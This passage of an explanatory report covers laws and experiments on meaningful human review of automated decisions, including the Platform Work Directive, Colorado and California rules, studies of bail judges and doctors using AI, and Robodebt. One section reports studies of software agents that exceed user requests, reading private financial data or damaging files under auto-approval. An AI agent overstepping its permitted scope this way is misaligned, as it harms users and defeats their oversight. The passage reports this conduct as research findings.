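- If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future.

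If the courier normally earns €600 a week, a four-week suspension leaves him €2,400 short even after he gets his account back. The directive requires compensation where correction is "not possible". Courts will have to decide whether that includes pay lost before the platform made the correction, and whether a simple factual error, such as blaming him for someone else's cancelled orders, infringes his rights. Article 11 leaves the review to the platform that made the decision, whereas the Digital Services Act lets users take an account ban to an outside body.

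EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. It isn't yet clear which, if any, had a complete law by then, but Germany and the Czech Republic almost certainly did not. According to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), Germany had published no draft by 28 September, and its upper house had just asked the government for a bill. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to start on 1 January 2027, a month late. Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS wrote its guide to the directive, *From gig to guarantee*.

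The delay matters to workers because, under EU case law, a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A driver in Berlin can't hold Uber to the two-week deadline until Germany puts the directive into national law. In the meantime, he can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, and German courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

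### The EU AI Act and the UK's 2025 changes

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include tools for hiring and for assessing people's credit. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

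Both articles impose duties to prepare for oversight, but neither gives the refused loan applicant a right to have her case reviewed. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to make significant decisions by software alone on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about a decision made this way, let them respond to it, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest it.

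The British act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts into statute what the EU authorities had said in guidance. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations to settle particular cases. A British lender can therefore refuse the loan applicant automatically with less legal risk than a German one, provided a person is ready to handle her complaint. The protection now depends heavily on how many people know they can complain and do so.

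### Colorado's definition of meaningful human review

Colorado has the most detailed definition of meaningful human review. In May 2026 the state repealed its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, and replaced it with a narrower law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law requires a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must have training, consider the available, relevant primary evidence, and understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output".

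The right covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It does not cover shop returns, and the law expressly excludes content moderation and fraud prevention, so neither the woman with the camera nor a banned Instagram user could rely on it. Even for decisions the right covers, a company must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". People can also have wrong personal data corrected, but not a score or prediction. The loan applicant could make a lender remove a debt she has repaid, but would then need the reviewer to reconsider the refusal without relying on the old score.

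The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that the rules presume a score influenced a decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analyzed substantial other information, with enough time, expertise and authority. The employer could probably do so if a hiring manager interviewed every candidate and studied their work. It could not if the manager took the top name on a ranked list, and it would need a very good explanation if a recruiter went through 200 applications at 90 seconds each.

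Evidence that the employer has sometimes overridden the software also counts, which gives employers a motive to reject a few good recommendations just to create that evidence.

If a candidate requests a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Since the employer has 30 days to send the first notice, a candidate who requests a review immediately could still wait 75 days, by which time someone else will usually have the job. The rules also forbid reviewers from using AI. This prevents a second model's output from being used to confirm the first's, but it makes reviews slower and more expensive when a file runs to hundreds of pages.

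According to Byte Back's (2026) summary, an August draft of the rules also required reviewers to be independent of the original decision-maker whenever feasible and shielded from managerial pressure. The draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable if the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing, which would stop a landlord from citing cost to refuse a review in such cases.

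It is not yet clear how this will work in practice. According to Staney, the adopted rules were not yet final in early December, and a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

### California's SB 947

California's new law for employees, SB 947, requires less of the reviewer. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Newsom vetoed its predecessor, a bill on automated decisions at work, in 2025, HR Dive reported.

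The final text of *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must get a written notice saying that a human reviewed the decision and naming a contact for more information.

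The corroboration requirement is weak because the reviewer may rely on the data that produced the output, instead of personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's actual work. Suppose a warehouse scanner credits one worker's parcels to a colleague, and the software recommends dismissing her for low productivity. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find the same numbers and can confirm the dismissal. Only someone who talked to her or watched her work would be likely to notice the mistake, and the law doesn't require either. The law does entitle her to a description of her data, which may help her find the error, but only after she has been dismissed.

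Legislators also narrowed the law before passing it. Earlier versions covered "workers" and the deactivation of their accounts, and one let workers sue for damages. The final version covers only employees, which excludes app drivers whom the law treats as self-employed. It leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. However, once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to discipline or dismiss a person, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system, which will be difficult for an employer that kept no record of its reviews.

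A separate set of California privacy rules starts on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If a business meets the test for a decision, the rules don't apply to that decision. If it doesn't, it generally has to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

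### A test of meaningful review

Courts and legislators have approached the problem from different directions, but they look for much the same things. A company that says a human reviewed its decision should be able to show that the reviewer:

- could change the result without asking anyone else, and that the change would take effect;
- looked at evidence other than the software's output, including anything the affected person wanted to add;
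- understood what the output measures and where it tends to go wrong;
- had enough time for a case of that length and difficulty;
- would not have lost pay, promotion or their job by disagreeing.

None of these laws clearly requires all five. The Platform Work Directive has strong provisions on the reviewer's authority and protection from punishment, but few on evidence. Colorado's statute has strong provisions on evidence and authority. SB 947 lets the reviewer check the software's conclusion against the software's own data.

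The five conditions make a good review possible but do not guarantee one. A well-trained reviewer with an hour for each file could meet all of them and still agree with every wrong recommendation.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, because they are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that requiring human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend by promising that staff will check it. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the result.

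Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

For years, clerks in Poland's job centres were officially free to reject the computer's profiles of unemployed people, but they almost never did. The profiling ended in 2019, after the Supreme Audit Office criticised it and the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis. Those institutions could see a pattern across the system that a clerk dealing with one unemployed person at a time could not.

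Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends human judgement on other grounds in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). An algorithm's decision about a person is based on what was true of similar people, but justice sometimes requires someone to consider whether that person differs from them in a way that matters. Public approval of a tool in advance, however thorough, can't replace this individual consideration. An approved returns system would still not take into account that a technician told the woman to bring her camera back.

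This defense covers only reviewers who look for such differences. Green could reply that the laws will mostly produce reviewers who don't. Experiments can test his first criticism. If reviewers catch few errors and introduce some of their own, the legal scholar Aziz Huq may be right to suggest, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), that people would be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

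The second criticism applies less to the newer laws than to the policies Green studied. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate their systems as well as individual decisions, and to stop using a system if necessary. Colorado's rules and SB 947 require the employer to prove what its reviewer did, which makes it harder to avoid responsibility by pointing to that person. A company might still keep a bad system running by correcting decisions only for the few customers who complain, so regulators would need to look at what the successful complaints have in common.

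Green's alternative is also designed for governments, which need public consent for what they do. A private bank doesn't need voters' approval to buy credit scores. If legislators dropped the right to human review because reviewers are unreliable, the bank would have no obvious reason to stop buying the scores, and the woman with a score of 62 would have the same score but no reviewer to show her payslips to.

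## Experiments on whether people override the right recommendations

A loan officer who reads an applicant's payslips helps her only if he can tell a wrong score from a right one. Green doubts that people can do this reliably. Researchers have tested whether child-welfare staff, judges, doctors and people supervising software agents can, with very mixed results.

### What a good override is

A good reviewer overrides the software when it is wrong and follows it when it is right. The number of overrides doesn't measure how often a reviewer does either. In the invented example below, two reviewers see the same 1,000 cases, and the software is right in 900 of them. Each case has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right one.

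| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer follows it | 870 | 50 |
| First reviewer overrides it | 30 | 50 |
| Second reviewer follows it | 760 | 40 |
| Second reviewer overrides it | 140 | 60 |

The first reviewer makes 80 overrides and is right in 920 cases (870 + 50), 20 more than the software alone. The second makes 200 overrides and corrects ten more of the software's errors than the first, but also changes 140 right answers to wrong ones, and so is right in 820 cases. An employer who looked only at errors caught would prefer the second reviewer.

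When there are only two possible answers, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one here, so a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The first reviewer is 15 times as likely, so their overrides raise accuracy. The second is only about four times as likely, so theirs lower it. If the software were right in 98% of cases, a reviewer would have to be more than 49 times as likely, and the first reviewer's overrides would lower accuracy too.

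Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some often cost more than others. If each of the software's errors cost a customer $500 and each bad override cost the firm $20, the first reviewer would save $24,400 and the second $27,200.

### Child-welfare staff who saw wrong scores

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff use it to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool labels the riskiest cases "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

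*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines decisions on 11,802 referrals, using a fault that researchers could not ethically have created. For a time, the database returned zeros for some records, so staff saw wrong scores. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label, but 57% of those given the label by mistake.

Staff did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Of the cases investigated, the county accepted for services more than half of those that should have scored higher and 15% of the others, so staff were evidently noticing real need.

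Staff still followed more than half of the mistaken labels. A label counts as mistaken here if the model would have given a different one with the right data, so some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could see the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. New staff who have only worked with a score might do worse.

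### Which bail judges override well

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city. By law, the judges had to release most people while limiting misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judges could disagree for any reason. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

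These overrides are hard to judge because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everybody below a given risk score, so their defendants show how often people with such scores commit misconduct. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from this to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm alone had been used to release the same share of defendants as each judge did. Holding the share constant avoids penalising judges simply for being lenient.

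On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm and the other 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by tossing a coin.

The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the bad ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have shown which judges were good. The two groups had similar politics and experience, although far fewer of the good judges had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the bad judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

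### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

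The average hides large differences between tasks. In two of them, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the software at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore it.

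### Doctors advised by language models

Those experiments predate today's language models, but medical studies from 2025 and 2026 have found something similar. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. CORA, an assistant running on Llama-4 Scout, then showed them an answer with citations, and they could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

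This is a clear gain, but the study's counts imply that CORA itself was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always agreeing with it. They switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where only CORA had been right, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 where only they had been right. They therefore missed 61 chances to correct themselves and gave up 17 right answers. Automation bias was the less frequent problem, though patients might reasonably object more to those 17 errors, because the physician had the right answer before consulting the software.

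One weakness of studies that rely on the software's natural errors is that the cases software gets wrong may also be hard for people. In an experiment on autism diagnosis, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong, according to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. Harder cases could explain some of that gap.

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong recommendations by planting errors for one group and not for another. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed the same six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9%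 for the group that got error-free advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial measures the harm done by bad advice, but it had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether AI helped overall.

Doctors may rely on AI less in a real clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers could not reliably tell from physicians' notes which physicians had help from the chatbot. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

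### People approving an agent's actions

Someone supervising a software agent may have to judge dozens of small steps in a row. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, for example by reading private financial data. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

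Setting rules gave the weakest protection against overreach. Participants who set rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of it than those who judged each action, and 14.5 points less than the model's reviews did. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group.

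These participants saw about 11 requests each, compared with 18 for the people who judged every action, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. But even the people who judged every action apparently let through about 40% of the agent's overreach. Some participants may have been happy for the agent to do a little extra, particularly as none of it affected their own money or files.

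Developers who use agents for real work sometimes stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the paper covers only reports of problems, it doesn't show how often approval works.

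### Changing how people review

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research that found people rely less on an AI's answer if they decide before seeing it. They can still switch from a right answer to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share was above 25%. The change corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

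Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer, which may be why the dermatologists passed up so much good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnoses both as a first opinion and as a second one. The best argument for deciding first may be that it leaves a record of what reviewers thought beforehand, so an organisation can check who was right when they and the software disagreed.

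Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing reviewers an AI's confidence, but a more recent trial did find a benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians to review six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points.

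The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families, so it was more like a second opinion than a measure of the software's own confidence. It should work best on errors that other models can recognise. If all the models miss the same error, the light will be green and the doctor will get no warning.

Explanations can help or harm, depending on their form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, most of them with advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possibilities followed its first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis in only about 30% of cases, and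 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate overall than radiologists without AI. Part of that gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step.

Citations sometimes led the dermatologists to give up correct answers. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The counts are small but the difference is large, so a citation that a reviewer only glances at may be worse than no citation.

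Organisations often ask staff for a reason when they reject a recommendation, as the Home Office does with its immigration tool. The closest experimental evidence suggests that this discourages good overrides, because writing a reason takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. A fairer rule would ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the software.

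A second reviewer can have the same one-sided effect. A risk tool used in American immigration detention stopped recommending release in June 2017. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers overrode its recommendations to detain only slightly more often afterwards, even though it made many more of those recommendations. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Allegheny County also required a supervisor's approval for ignoring a mandatory label but not for following one. A supervisor who sees only the overrides can stop a bad override but can't catch a wrong recommendation that the first reviewer accepted.

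Employers could also use planted errors to test their own reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

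An employer would need a fairly large test to measure how well its reviewers catch errors. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate between about 58% and 92%. The test should also include correct recommendations that look doubtful, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Even then, it would probably overstate how well reviewers do in practice. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and half of those in the Pakistan study, and someone checking a system that errs once in 1,000 cases has much less reason to stay alert.

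### Simulations of a right to override city systems

An override also needs something safe to switch to. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a scheme for overriding automated power grids, heating and traffic lights. An engineer could pause a system for up to four hours, a city official for up to 72 hours, and a civic board with community members for up to 30 days. During the pause, the system would run on a fallback plan that the city had already tested, such as fixed traffic-light timings with a walk phase in every cycle.

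Mushkani tried this in computer simulations with synthetic data:

- In a power shortage, the override left total cuts unchanged at 76.5 megawatt-hours but reduced the part borne by people with medical or accessibility needs from 49.7 to 14.2.
- In a community centre on a cold day, it spared older visitors two uncomfortable hours and used about 1% more energy.
- On a grid of 16 junctions, it cut the median pedestrian's wait from 90 to 56 seconds and added six seconds to the average vehicle's delay.

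These results show that the fallback plans can work as designed, with modest trade-offs, when the original controller was treating some people badly. They don't test human judgement, because the override in the power and traffic simulations began when a measurement crossed a threshold, such as a median pedestrian wait of more than 60 seconds. Nobody had to notice the problem or decide whether it was serious. The original power controller was also built in a way that put the vulnerable group at a disadvantage, which made it easy to improve on. A field trial would have to count how often officials paused a system that was working well and how often they left a bad one running.

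### Why some reviewers do better than others

Reviewers do best when they have relevant information that the software lacks. The hotline staff had the telephone call and the correct records. Most of the medical experiments gave the doctor and the model the same written case, so these experiments may underestimate what doctors contribute in a clinic, where they can examine the patient. But extra information is only useful to people who can tell which parts matter. The bail judges all had facts that the algorithm did not use, and most of the judges made worse decisions by using those facts.

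Workload is another difference, although time pressure didn't make the pathologists accept wrong advice more often. When they did accept it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. For agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that developers look less closely at each request as the number in a session grows. This is plausible but still a hypothesis. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that treats 50 approvals from a tired user as a preference could ask less often just when the user has stopped paying attention.

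Feedback may matter as much, though these studies didn't isolate it. A judge who detains someone never finds out whether that person would have turned up in court, and the outcomes judges do hear about can mislead them. In the bail study, the weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, but their accuracy didn't improve. Similarly, a firm that reviews refund requests sees the losses from those it should have refused but learns little about the honest customers it turned away.

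Finally, a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One likely reason is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice is partly protected from blame if the person reoffends, while a judge who releases someone against that advice isn't. The alleged pressure on UnitedHealth's staff to follow predicted discharge dates would work in the same way.

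More scrutiny doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits soon after the vote.

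## Robodebt and the repayment of wrongly raised debts

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Under it, a person could receive a demand for thousands of dollars without any official having looked at their payslips. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later repaid the money, but it will still be paying compensation in 2028.

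### How averaging created false debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because the benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in it. The tax office's figures usually cover a whole year. Robodebt combined the two kinds of record as follows:

1. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period.
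2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person might have received too much benefit.
3. An automatic letter told the person about the difference and asked for an explanation.
4. If the person didn't supply enough information, the department treated the average as their real income and raised a debt.
5. It collected the debt by cutting later benefits, keeping tax refunds or taking money from bank accounts.

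For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then lose her job and draw benefits for six months, truthfully reporting no earnings. If her income is spread evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, it comes to A$1,000 in each, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 in a fortnight would reduce her benefit by A$450. The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

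Both records in this example are accurate, so correcting her data would not have helped. Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people who move on and off benefits often have irregular earnings, so the method was least reliable for many of the people the department used it on.

The mismatch was still a fair reason to ask her a question. The department went wrong by treating the lack of a good answer as proof of a debt. Before Robodebt, officials usually looked into a mismatch themselves and could require an employer to hand over payroll records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to find the payslips, sometimes years later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the conclusion of the Royal Commission into the scheme that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did".

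Robodebt involved no machine learning. Its central calculation was a fixed rule that divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings. But an insurer that stops paying for a patient's care on her predicted discharge date makes the same mistake, because it uses an estimate in place of a fact that somebody could have checked. A learned model might have estimated a welfare recipient's fortnightly earnings more accurately, but the government would still have needed evidence of what the recipient earned before demanding money.

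The rule's simplicity made the repair easier because the government could work out which debts depended on averaging. A company that retrains its model every few months could do the same only if it had kept each version and the data behind each decision.

### Why warnings and tribunal losses did not stop it

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), which Beach quotes at length, describes advice from lawyers at the Department of Social Services in late 2014 that the law required the government to look at what people actually earned in each fortnight. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet left out averaging and the legal risk, and stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

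The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. He has rejected the findings against him.

The Commission considered it apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Alan Tudge, the minister then running it, responded to critics partly by using information about benefit recipients in the media. The Commission called this an abuse of power, which Tudge denies. It also found that deception by officials had influenced an Ombudsman's report on the scheme. An outside investigator can do little about a faulty system if the agency running it controls what the investigator learns.

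People who took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won, and the tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. But each decision cancelled only one person's debt. The department generally didn't appeal, so these cases never reached a court that could have made a ruling binding on all the debts. Each loss cost the department a few thousand dollars, far less than the hundreds of millions it would have cost to apply the tribunal's reasoning to everyone.

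The government could also end a court case by withdrawing the debt, as it did after Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019. But on 27 November 2019 it conceded the case of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish her debt. The same reasoning applied to every debt that rested on averaging alone. That month the department stopped raising such debts, and the law firm Gordon Legal began a class action for the people affected. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia in the next government, dates the end of the scheme to 2020, after the court's finding.

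### Returning the money

The government used its own records to identify debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging, so refunds did not depend on whether someone had appealed. In November 2020 it agreed to repay the A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation. It also had to cancel roughly A$1 billion that it had demanded but never collected.

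Some people had been overpaid benefits, so the department had to recalculate their debts from better evidence. Suppose it had demanded A$3,000 from a man and collected A$2,000. If his payslips showed an overpayment of A$500, the department had taken A$1,500 too much. If they showed an overpayment of A$2,500, he still owed A$500, although the original demand was unlawful.

A court approved the interest payment in June 2021, and the government distributed it in 2022. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* notes that the A$112 million included legal costs. Even before those costs, the payment averaged only about A$290 for each of the 381,000 people. It gave them some compensation for being without the money, but did not cover the loans people had taken out to pay the debts or any illness the demands had caused.

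### The second settlement

The Royal Commission, which sat from August 2022 to July 2023, made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The documents supported a new claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the first settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation. Because the case settled, no court has decided whether the officials committed misfeasance. Beach thought the case against them was stronger for the period from 2017, when they had more warning.

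Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. People can take a fixed payment or ask for an individual assessment. The fixed amounts depend on what happened to the debt:

| The person's debt | Fixed payment | Must show a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on averaging, and the government collected more than the person owed | A$1,750 | No |
| Relied on averaging, but the government collected nothing | A$1,000 | Yes |
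| Relied on averaging at first, but the person really owed at least what they paid | A$1,000 | Yes |
| Relied on income details the person sent in after the letter | None | Not eligible |

An individual assessment can pay much more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, but the claimant has to provide evidence. One objector told the court that people in severe hardship at the time often couldn't afford the medical help that would have produced it. The fixed payment avoids this difficulty for most people who repaid money, but it gives the same A$1,750 to someone who was briefly annoyed and someone who lost their home and has no documents.

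Unlike the first settlement, this one required people to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, and the court later accepted registrations up to 15 May. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is fewer than three in ten of the 433,000 with unlawful debts. Some of the others may have decided that the payment wasn't worth the trouble, but illness, a change of address or distrust of official letters would also keep people from registering, much as they keep patients from appealing.

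Any compensation left over goes back to the government, which gains if people with valid claims don't apply. Automatically paying A$1,750 to each of the 381,000 people who had repaid money would have cost about A$667 million, more than the whole fund, leaving nothing extra for those who had suffered most. A smaller automatic payment, with individual claims on top, would have reached more people and still left money for serious cases.

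Omni Bridgeway, which helped fund the litigation, gets A$35 million of the compensation under Beach's orders. It went to the appeals court over the amount in August (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

*New robodebt class action settlement*, by Services Australia, which now runs the benefits service Centrelink, lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, about 12 years after some people received their demands in 2016. Parliament also had to pass a law in September 2026 to exempt the payouts from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without that exemption, compensation for an unlawful benefit debt could have reduced the person's current benefits.

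The New Daily puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This is roughly the sum of the two settlements and all the unlawful debts, including the A$1 billion the government never collected. Besides refunding what people had paid, the government is paying up to A$660.5 million, including A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs in the second settlement.

### What the payments could not repair

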